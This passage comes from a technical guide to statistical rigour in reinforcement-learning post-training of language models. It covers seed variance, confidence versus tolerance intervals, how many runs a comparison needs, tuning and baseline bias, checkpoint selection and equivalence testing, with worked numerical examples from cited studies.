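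Counts of arithmetic operations aren't standardised either. For a model with N parameters and T tokens, Tan and colleagues count 6NT operations, the usual estimate for training. Shen and colleagues count 10NT, adding 2NT for generating the answers and 2NT for running the reference policy. For the same run, the second count is 67% higher.

Counting only training compute doesn't affect rankings if every method has the same ratio of generation to training. But suppose one method trains on all its answers, another discards half of its answers before training, and neither uses a reference policy. Per token generated, the second method appears to use 50% less compute than the first if only training is counted, but 37.5% less if generation is included.

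KL divergence isn't in the table because it measures drift, not cost.

### From checkable rewards to learned rewards

The fits by Khatri and colleagues show how a policy's pass rate approaches a limit when software checks the answers. They don't apply to learned rewards, because a rising sigmoid can't represent the fall in quality that overoptimisation causes. A sigmoid fitted closely to the first 400 iterations of the fast run in the earlier gold-reward example would predict about 1.78 or more at iteration 1,000, when the true value was 0.79.

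A sigmoid fitted to the learned reward could accurately forecast the wrong quantity. Even when the scores come from a common evaluator, the formula has to allow them to peak and then decline.

In Khatri and colleagues' mathematics runs, the software checked only the final answer, so a high pass rate doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. It also doesn't show that the model improved at other tasks. In the study by Tan and colleagues, training on mathematics hardly changed performance on code and science questions, and some larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

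Which model scores higher can also depend on how many attempts each one gets. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In those cases, the trained and original models' curves cross when plotted against the number of attempts. But on a planning task called BoxNet, training raised the first share from 3.8% to 9.9% and the second from 34% to 51%.

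When training curves cross, a paper can report the compute each method needs to reach several stated scores instead of claiming that one method is "faster". Method X reaches 0.40 in about 890 GPU-hours and Y in about 1,830. Y reaches 0.55 in about 7,800 GPU-hours, and X never reaches it. The paper should also describe batch size, answer length and hardware in enough detail for readers to convert these figures to whichever resource they have least of.

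Khatri and colleagues draw solid lines over the fitted range, dashed lines beyond it and separate markers for later measurements, so readers can easily check the forecast. Reporting the range of ceilings found by refitting the curve without its last points would also help. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%, but the researchers still describe such fits as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute. If a paper's main claim is that one method will overtake another, the researchers should continue both runs past the predicted crossing.

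## How much training runs vary, and how to compare them

Continuing two runs past the point where their curves are predicted to cross shows which run finishes higher, but another pair trained with the same two methods may finish in the opposite order. The seed affects which answers the policy writes, and the policy then learns from those answers, so small early differences can grow. To make a claim about the methods rather than two particular policies, researchers therefore need to estimate how much the result would change if they trained again.

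In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, with the same settings and different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average curves looked like those of two different methods, and the gap was statistically significant. This shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often, since it is only one of 126 ways to split the ten runs.

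### Cue-GRPO and GRPO over three seeds

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) compares ordinary GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that groups the correct answers to each problem by the techniques they use, such as modular arithmetic or splitting into cases, and gives more credit to answers in small groups. This is meant to keep the policy able to solve a problem in several ways, which should help most when it gets many attempts.

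The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with each method, using the same three seeds. They tested each trained model on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and scored it by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The table shows Cue-GRPO's lead over the GRPO run with the same seed, in percentage points. The means and intervals are calculated here from the published scores.

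| Attempts (k) | Seed 7 | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Mean lead | 95% paired t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −1.8 to +2.1 |
| 32 | +0.6 | +1.3 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| 128 | +2.1 | +3.0 | +0.6 | +1.9 | −1.1 to +4.9 |
| 256 | +3.4 | +4.4 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +0.8 to +6.0 |

At 256 attempts, the three leads have a standard deviation of 1.05, so the standard error of their mean is 1.05/√3, or 0.61. The interval is

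3.37 ± 4.30 × 0.61.

The multiplier of 4.30 comes from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom. It is large because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With ten pairs of runs, it would be 2.26.

The results support a gain at 256 attempts, though its size could be anywhere from under 1 point to 6 points. At one attempt, Cue-GRPO could be anywhere from nearly 2 points worse to 2 points better, so it is unclear whether there is a gain. This fits the claim by Cao and colleagues that the benefit is most reliable when the policy gets many attempts.

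The paper's main results come from seed 42, which had the largest lead of the three seeds at every number of attempts. That would happen by chance one time in three at any single number of attempts, so it isn't a sign of selection. But readers who see only the main results will expect leads of 1.0 and 4.4 points, while the three-seed averages are 0.1 and 3.4.

### Assumptions behind the interval

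A t interval from three pairs assumes that the leads come from a roughly normal distribution, which can't be checked with only three values. Training sometimes fails outright, which gives the distribution a long lower tail. If one run in five collapses, a set of three runs will include no collapses about half the time.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The accuracies were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the weakest run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The researchers think this run looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between seeds, but three runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

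The comparison also assumes that runs can be paired by seed. At 256 attempts, seed 42 gave both methods their best score, so subtracting one score from the other removed much of the variation. Without pairing, the interval is about −3 to +10. At one attempt, however, the same seed gave Cue-GRPO its best score and GRPO its worst. A shared seed can fix the order of the problems, but the two policies soon write different answers, so it is unclear how much the runs in a pair have in common.

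Training runs with the same seed may still give different results. Cao and colleagues trained GRPO again with seed 42 for a separate set of experiments, and this run solved 37.8% of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 41.7% for the main GRPO run. They advise against comparing the two sets of results directly, and the evaluations sampled different numbers of answers, so the gap may have several causes. But this 3.9-point gap is larger than Cue-GRPO's 3.0-point lead over GRPO in the main experiment.

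Finally, the interval applies only to repeat runs of this recipe. Another model or training set could give a different average lead. Cao and colleagues found a lead of 3.4 points at 256 attempts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is encouraging, but they report only one run of each method on that model.

### Prompts, answers, judges and training runs

Training isn't the only source of chance differences in a score.

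| Source of variation | What a repetition would change | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The test questions | More prompts |
| Sampled answers | The answers that the same policy writes | More answers per prompt |
| Judges | The person or model that rates an answer | More judges, or clearer instructions |
| Training runs | The policy itself | More runs |

Error bars in papers often cover just one of these sources. For seed 42, Cao and colleagues counted each policy's correct answers in 256 attempts at every problem. Cue-GRPO averaged 2.52 more correct answers per problem, and resampling the 90 problems gave a 95% interval of 1.14 to 4.09. Divided by 256, that is a pass@1 lead of 1.0 percentage point, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.6. The other two seeds gave differences of −0.1 and −0.5 points, both outside that interval.

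The interval correctly estimates how much the lead would change if the same two policies faced another 90 problems of the same kind. Because the calculation holds both policies fixed, a band over prompts doesn't measure how much the lead would change if the researchers trained again, however many prompts they use.

Chance in sampling answers affects results most when success is rare. With 256 attempts per problem, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO missed, and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO missed. Of the about 46,000 answers the two policies wrote, only 18 were correct answers to those 12 problems. If a policy solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, a new set of 256 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no correct answer. A second evaluation of the same policies could therefore change the lead by several problems.

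Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable word at each step, doesn't fully remove this variation. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained Qwen3-8B model twice on 200 mathematics problems with greedy decoding. The verdict changed on 8% of the problems when the server handled 64 requests at once, and on 2% when it handled them one at a time. In another comparison, the unchanged model appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine.

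Small prompt sets can be just as unreliable. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recalls that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when he expanded it to 500 samples.

More training runs can't correct for a judge that favours one method. They only give a more precise estimate of a biased win rate.

To see where extra effort helps, suppose that researchers compare two methods using R pairs of runs, P prompts and A answers from each policy to each prompt. If they reuse the same prompts for every run and the judge makes no errors, the variance of the average lead is roughly

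S²(runs)/R + S²(prompts)/P + S²(answers)/(R × P × A),

where each S is the standard deviation of the lead that comes from one source. Take invented values of 2 points for runs, 20 for prompts and 40 for answers.

| Design | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|
| 1 pair of runs, 500 prompts, 4 answers each | 2.4 points |
| 1 pair of runs, 5,000 prompts, 4 answers each | 2.0 points |
| 4 pairs of runs, 500 prompts, 4 answers each | 1.4 points |

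Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error, because most of it already comes from variation between runs. With only one pair of runs, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, however many prompts are used. If the evaluation were very noisy, adding prompts or answers would be a more efficient way to reduce the error than adding runs.

### Standard deviations, standard errors and intervals

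Shaded bands around a curve can represent several quantities, and their width depends greatly on which one is plotted. The table uses invented runs with an average score of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, and assumes scores are normally distributed.

| Quantity | 10 runs | 100 runs | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.0 | How far individual runs spread around their average |
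| Standard error | 0.63 | 0.20 | How precisely the runs determine the average |
| 95% confidence interval | 68.6 to 71.4 | 69.6 to 70.4 | A range for the method's true average |
| 95% tolerance interval, with 95% confidence | 63.2 to 76.8 | 65.5 to 74.5 | A range meant to contain at least 95% of future runs |

Adding runs shrinks the standard error and the width of the confidence interval toward zero, but it doesn't make training more reliable. The tolerance interval can't get narrower than about 66 to 74, because individual runs vary that much.

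A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. It doesn't give the range where the next run will probably fall. If the interval is computed from 100 runs, about 84% of individual runs would fall outside it.

The quantity to plot depends on the reader. Someone who wants to know whether method B is better on average needs a confidence interval for the difference, which can go in the panel of differences described earlier. A developer who can train only once should care more about the tolerance interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) discusses tolerance intervals for this purpose. But the standard formula assumes normality, so it will understate the risk if a method sometimes collapses.

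Two methods can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If each method's average has a standard error of 1 point, each interval extends about 2 points either way, so the intervals overlap when the averages are 3 points apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.4 points, and the 3-point gap is just over twice that, which makes it significant at the 5% level.

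### Measured variation between runs

No single figure describes how much language-model training runs vary. Each row below comes from three seeds, with standard deviations (SDs) calculated from the published results.

| Study and measure | Results with three seeds | SD, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, accuracy on Greek reasoning | 76.2, 68.7, 76.4 | 4.4 |
| Cao and colleagues, GRPO pass@256 | 43.3, 47.8, 44.4 | 2.3 |
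| Cao and colleagues, GRPO pass@1 | 8.4, 7.6, 8.7 | 0.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, AIME gain from self-training by majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, AIME gain from a stronger teacher | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 1.4 |

How much training runs vary depends on the measure as well as the method. The same three GRPO runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 with one attempt and 2.3 with 256 attempts. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed the seed, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, but the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and all three models reasoned in Greek.

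In experiments by Xu and colleagues, three seeds were enough to show that training on a stronger model's answers helped, but too few to tell whether majority-vote self-training did. Training on the stronger model's answers gained 14.5 points on average, with a 95% t interval from 11.0 to 18.0. Majority-vote self-training, in which the model trains on those of its own answers that agree with its most common result, gained 0.8 points on average, with an interval from −5.1 to +6.8.

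In a reinforcement learning version of self-training, three runs with different seeds received identical data in the same order, and all three collapsed into endless repetition. One run collapsed after one update, another after two and the last after three, so a comparison at a fixed early checkpoint would have given very different impressions depending on the seed.

Some comparisons vary far less between seeds. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with VEPO, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over different correct answers, using paired runs on three seeds. VEPO's accuracy leads were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model (SD 0.2), and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one (SD 0.3). Averaging over six benchmarks, with 32 answers to each problem, removes much of the evaluation noise and may explain part of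 the difference from the other studies. Fu and colleagues say that three seeds are enough to support repeatability but not strong claims of statistical significance.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

The necessary number follows from the run-to-run SD and the smallest gain worth detecting. Suppose researchers train n runs of each method without pairing them, and both methods have the same SD, σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

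σ × √(2/n).

To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the measured gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Chance will push about half the measurements below the true gain, so a true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the test only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true gain G has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Therefore

G = 2.80 × σ × √(2/n),

and solving for n gives

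n ≈ 16 × (σ/G)².

The more exact multiplier is 15.7, which gives these counts for each method.

| Run-to-run SD | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula treats the SD as known, so when it gives a small number of runs, adding one or two is wise. With an SD of 0.5, about three runs of each method would reliably detect a 2-point gain. If the runs come in pairs, about 8 × (SD of the paired differences / G)² pairs are enough, where G is the gain to detect. This can be far fewer runs when a shared seed makes the two runs in a pair similar.

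Borrowing an SD from another paper is risky because published values range from 0.2 to 4.4 points. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends estimating it with a pilot study, but a pilot of three runs gives only a rough estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, for example, calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their SD of 4.4. If the SD is 4.4 points, they would need about 11 runs per method to detect the largest effect they had measured, 6.3 points, with 90% power. At the two ends of the interval, they would need about 3 runs or about 400.

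A small pilot can also understate the variation between runs by chance. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, which their fast simulator made practical. The average half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 40% of the mean score with three seeds to 22% with five, and more slowly after that. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and later ones didn't. These are control tasks, so the percentages don't transfer to language models, but any small sample can understate variation in the same way.

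### Final score, area and time to a threshold

Researchers have to reduce each curve to a number before they can average over runs. The final score suits a developer who will train for a fixed length and use the last checkpoint. It doesn't show how quickly the run reached that score, and it can depend heavily on one noisy evaluation. Averaging the scores from the last few checkpoints reduces that noise, but the comparison is fair only if every method gets the same treatment.

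The area under the curve is the average score over the whole run. It uses every evaluation and is higher for runs that improve early. Time to a threshold is the amount of training a run needs to reach a stated score. This is directly useful in practice, but it depends on the threshold chosen.

For example, method A gains 1.0 unit steadily over 200 iterations and then stays level until iteration 1,000. Method B gains 1.2 units steadily over all 1,000 iterations.

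| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Final gain | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Average gain over the run (area divided by length) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Iterations to gain 0.9 | 180 | 750 |
| Iterations to gain 1.1 | Never | 917 |

The area also depends on where training stops. If both methods continue unchanged to iteration 3,000, with B staying at 1.2 after iteration 1,000, B moves ahead with an average gain of 1.0, compared with 0.97 for A. For learned reward, researchers should subtract the starting policy's score before calculating the area, because the reward's zero point is arbitrary and would otherwise affect ratios between methods.

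Tomilin and colleagues found that ranking four methods by average area under the reward curve gave a different order from ranking them by final reward. P3O, a method that penalises unsafe behaviour more heavily the longer it continues, had the highest average area. It also broke the safety limit most during training on all but one task, which neither reward measure would show.

Some runs never reach a threshold, and leaving them out makes a method look better. If three of five runs take 300, 350 and 400 iterations and the other two never reach the threshold, the average of the successful runs is 350. The median over all five is 400, and the success rate is 60%. A report should give the success rate alongside any time to threshold.

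"Area under the curve" can also mean the area under pass rate plotted against attempts per problem, measured after training has finished, as in the AUC@256 that Cao and colleagues report. Half of that horizontal axis lies between 128 and 256 attempts, so the measure gives more weight to large numbers of attempts. Cue-GRPO scored higher on it with all three seeds, by 1.90, 2.86 and 0.63 points, but the 95% paired t interval for the mean difference is −1.0 to +4.6, which includes zero.

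### Robust averages and the bootstrap

One extreme run can dominate an ordinary mean. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. They pool normalised scores across tasks as well as runs, so there are usually enough results to discard half.

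The interquartile mean can hide a failed run. Suppose seven runs score between 2.0 and 2.3 and an eighth collapses to −15. The ordinary mean is close to 0, which describes none of the runs. The interquartile mean is about 2.15, which describes the successful runs well but doesn't show that a developer who trains once would have had a one in eight chance of getting a useless model. Plotting every run, or reporting the collapse rate beside the interquartile mean, shows this risk.

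Agarwal and colleagues calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap. For a single task, they randomly draw the same number of runs as in the original set, with replacement, and average their scores. They repeat this thousands of times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. With several tasks, they resample the runs separately within each task. The method doesn't require normally distributed scores, and it works for summaries such as the interquartile mean, whose confidence intervals have no simple formula.

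With very few runs, though, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. For Cue-GRPO at 256 attempts, no resampled average can fall below the smallest lead, 2.3, or above the largest, 4.4. The chance of drawing the smallest lead all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% left out at each end, so the 95% bootstrap interval is 2.3 to 4.4. The t interval is wider, at 0.8 to 6.0.

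If one method's lead over another is equally likely to fall above or below its true average in each run, the leads from three runs all land on the same side a quarter of the time. A 95% bootstrap interval from three runs therefore contains the true average only 75% of the time. With five runs, the full range of leads contains it 94% of the time, and the bootstrap interval is narrower than that range. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) warn about bootstrap intervals from few runs in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*. For three to five runs of a well-behaved method, a t interval is the safer default, and the individual results should appear beside it.

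### Bands around whole curves and repeated tests

Most shaded bands are pointwise, meaning that each checkpoint has its own 95% interval. But a claim that one method leads throughout training is about the whole curve, and the chance that all the intervals contain the true average is usually lower than 95%. With 20 independent checkpoints, it would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

A simultaneous band contains the entire true curve 95% of the time. The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% error allowance equally among the checkpoints (a Bonferroni correction). For 20 checkpoints, this makes the band about 1.8 times as wide as separate 95% intervals with ten runs, and 4.6 times as wide with three. The band is usually wider than necessary, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run tend to be high or low together. With enough runs, researchers can get a narrower band by resampling complete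 curves, which preserves that correlation.

Extra checkpoints also add less information when their noise is correlated. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints and fades as they get further apart, 20 checkpoints carry about as much information about a run's average level as two independent measurements.

The same risk grows with the number of benchmarks, methods and measures. If two methods are identical, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Cao and colleagues report scores at eight different numbers of attempts for each seed, and the paired interval excludes zero only at 256 attempts, where the p-value is about 0.03. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would require a p-value below 0.006. That is too strict here, because all eight scores come from the same answers and the method was meant to help with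 many attempts. Cao and colleagues could have avoided the problem by naming pass@256 as the main measure before training.

### When repeated runs cost too much

Researchers who train large models can reasonably object that these seed counts require too much compute. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours. Training 16 runs of that length for each of two methods would take 3.2 million GPU-hours, about eight times the compute of their whole project. Jordan and colleagues conclude that even in ordinary reinforcement learning, rigorous benchmarking often takes more compute than is practical, and they propose doing other kinds of experiments alongside it.

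One option is to measure run-to-run variation on a smaller model. Fu and colleagues found similar SDs at the two model sizes they tested, which is encouraging, but both models were small. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether models that use only some of their parameters for each token vary more. An SD from a small model is still better than no estimate, and one or two repeat runs at full size can show whether it is badly wrong.

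Another approach is to test fewer variants and repeat the important ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained many versions of their model before they checked the effect of the seed, which was larger than every data or recipe difference they had measured from single runs. Only one accuracy effect held up, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. They found it by comparing groups among 15 separately trained models, and random grouping would produce a difference that large with a probability of 0.0008.

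Runs with different settings can partly substitute for repeated runs if theory predicts a trend across the settings. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs under six rewards, from one that checked only small inputs to one that checked all inputs. Stricter rewards led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory on hard problems, but more that gave wrong answers. If strictness had no effect, the chance of six runs falling in any one predicted order would be 1 in 720. They also report that the trade-off persists across seeds for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

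Evaluation noise takes much less compute to measure than training variation. Xu and colleagues point out that every training run starts from the same untrained model, so a study that tests each run before training already has repeated evaluations of one policy. They had 11 such evaluations and found that four were too few for a stable estimate of one of their measures. These repeats show how much of a gap could come from sampled answers and the server, but they don't measure training variation.

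If the budget allows only one run of each method, the results can show that a method works at that scale and can reach a given score, but not how reliably it does so or whether a small lead is due to the method rather than variation between runs.

Computing time is less of an obstacle for Cue-GRPO. At the speeds Cao and colleagues report, training one pair of policies takes about 22 hours on a single processor, so seven more pairs, bringing the total to ten, would take just over six days. If the SDs stayed the same, ten pairs would narrow the interval from ±1.9 points to ±0.6 at one attempt, and from ±2.6 to ±0.8 at 256 attempts. A graph should show all ten leads as separate points, along with their mean and its t interval, and mark the seed used for the main results.

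## Tuning, checkpoint choice and what a report should state

Repeated runs with different seeds show how much a result varies when the settings stay the same. If researchers tuned their own method extensively but ran the older method with the software's default settings, the comparison is biased no matter how many seeds they used.

### How tuning changes rankings

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies with a standard deviation of 3 points across plausible settings, such as learning rates and KL coefficients. Researchers try 5 settings for one method and 40 for the other, and keep the best of each. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 5 is on average 3.5 points above the method's mean and the best of 40 is 6.5 points above, so the second method leads by 3 points only because more settings were tried.

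The largest study of this effect used control tasks, not language models. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues trained ten algorithms on recorded data from simulated robots, mazes and Atari games, with about 200 settings for most pairs of algorithm and data set. On 49 of the data sets, they also ran the original code with published settings. In those runs, the algorithm BCQ beat another, IQL, but after tuning IQL beat BCQ. The tuned runs also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

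In the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. In the Atari games, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 settings while the scores kept rising. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise. They also found that in 92% of cases, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so running each setting with several seeds is most useful once the search has found a good region.

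Tuning can matter just as much for language models. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, while DPO's improvement over the starting checkpoint was 176 points. The worst combinations left the model below its starting checkpoint, so a badly tuned DPO baseline can lose all of DPO's benefit. A wider grid would probably include even worse settings, so the 295-point gap depends partly on which values the researchers tried.

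Good settings also depend on the model, the data and the test. Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or preference data sets. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat benchmarks was a fifth of the best one for fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. Validation loss was a poor guide to performance on either kind of test, and for the smallest model, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst for chat.

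Giving every method the same settings can still make a comparison unfair. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics problems, using shared settings and five seeds each. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. Li lists a single β of 0.1, whereas *Pre-DPO* (2025) searches values of 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. SimPO averages log probabilities over tokens, which puts them on a much smaller scale and calls for a larger β. If SimPO ran with β = 0.1, the setting could explain much of its deficit.

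A paper should therefore state how many settings it tried for each method and over what ranges. *Pre-DPO* searches 15 settings for DPO and up to 20 for SimPO, but the extra attempts raise the expected maximum by only about 0.13 standard deviations. Trying the same number of settings for each method is suitable for comparing how good each can be. A comparison at fixed compute should instead give each method equal GPU-hours, so the method that needs less compute per run gets more attempts.

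Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage procedure in their guide to reinforcement learning experiments. Researchers first choose the settings using several runs, widening the search if the best value lies at the edge of the range, and then run the comparison. Using new seeds for the comparison keeps a lucky tuning run out of the reported result.

### Weak baselines

A software fault can also weaken a baseline. Several papers had reported that methods blending supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL) beat SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) re-examined these blended methods in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*.

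Two bugs had weakened the SFT baseline. To save memory, training software splits each batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients before it updates the model. The more serious bug silently dropped every gradient except the first piece's. The other bug gave the wrong weight to pieces of different lengths. With both bugs, the baseline averaged 48.3% on six benchmarks. It rose to 49.1% when the researchers fixed only the weighting, to 53.4% when they fixed only the gradients, and to 54.0% when they fixed both. The blended methods ran on different software, so the gradient bug hurt only the baseline they were compared with.

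Even without a bug, poor settings lowered the SFT baseline's score nearly as much. When Limozin and colleagues used the settings one paper reported for its SFT baseline, they again got 48.3%. Settings from two of the other papers gave 53.8%, which cut the published method's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

With a sound SFT stage, the ordinary two-stage pipeline averaged 57.0% on mathematics, compared with 53.2% for the best published blend. Most of the blends' scores came from their own papers, and only two were reproductions, with one seed each. On tests outside mathematics, the best blend still scored higher, at 62.5% against 59.9%. The results remove the evidence that blending was better at mathematics, though they don't show that it is useless.

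How researchers test the untrained model also matters. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published models with one set-up, choosing suitable sampling settings for each. The table shows some of their results for R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and for models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning. Each figure is the mean and standard deviation over repeated evaluations of one trained model.

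| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. They did confirm DeepScaleR's improvement. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The AIME figures are averages over ten evaluations, so their standard errors are about a third of the standard deviations in the table.

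Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), a review of seven papers. One of these, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before this training. If the trained model's score of about 71% is right, the gain is less than 7 points.

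But the trained model might also score higher in a better set-up. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not re-test the trained models, so their critique shows that the size of the gain is unknown, not that there was no gain. Measuring the gain requires testing the starting model and every trained model with the same prompts, sampling settings, answer limits and answer-checking software.

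### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers who save many checkpoints often report the best one. If they choose it using the same scores they report, the reported score will be too high on average, even if each checkpoint's score is unbiased.

Suppose a run's true win rate is 60% at every checkpoint, and the researchers test each checkpoint on 500 prompts. Each measured win rate then has a standard error of 2.2 points. The table shows the expected highest measured win rate if the errors are independent and roughly normal.

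| Checkpoints tested | Expected highest measured win rate | True win rate of the chosen checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 60% |
| 20 | 64.1% | 60% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 60% |

If each method reports its best-scoring checkpoint, a method with 20 saved checkpoints would appear to beat an identical method with 5 by about 1.5 points. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint shrinks this effect because the errors become correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the amount by which selection inflates the best score from 20 checkpoints falls from 4.1 points to 2.9.

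Choosing a checkpoint is still worthwhile when some really are better. If true win rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate out of 20 has, on average, a measured win rate of 64.5% and a true one of 60.8%. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another gives a score that is right on average, because luck on the selection prompts doesn't carry over.

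A paper should also give the final checkpoint's score, since it can lead to a different conclusion from the best checkpoint's score. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent, a model that clicks and types to complete small tasks on web pages. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 49.1% of 55 episodes. One run with a moderately high learning rate reached 50.9% after the first round, then dropped to between 35% and 40%. Reporting only the best checkpoint, which was no worse than the starting model, would hide that the agent was much worse by the end of training.

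The researchers checked whether they had missed a gain by testing only final checkpoints. Their strongest stable run improved by 3.6 points at its best checkpoint (95% interval 0 to 9.1). They seem to have chosen and tested checkpoints on the same episodes, which would favour finding a gain, so the lack of a clear improvement is more convincing.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

A non-significant difference may mean that two methods perform alike, or that the experiment was too small to separate them. To claim equality, researchers have to show that any difference is too small to matter.

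An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two methods falls within a chosen margin. The researchers choose the margin before they see the results, such as 5 points either way. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and call the methods equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a difference above +5 and one to rule out a difference below −5.

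Gan and colleagues applied this test to their five strongest configurations, using 275 episodes for each. Four were equivalent to the starting model within 5 points; one of these had an interval from −2.7 to +4.1. The fifth had an interval from 0 to +15, so it was neither clearly better nor equivalent. Calling its result "no significant difference" would have hidden a possible gain of 15 points. When the researchers trained that configuration with six seeds, it averaged 49.7% on the original 55 episodes, almost the same as the starting model's 49.1%, so the large lead had come from a lucky training run.

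The four equivalence results apply to particular trained policies. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers need an interval over training runs.

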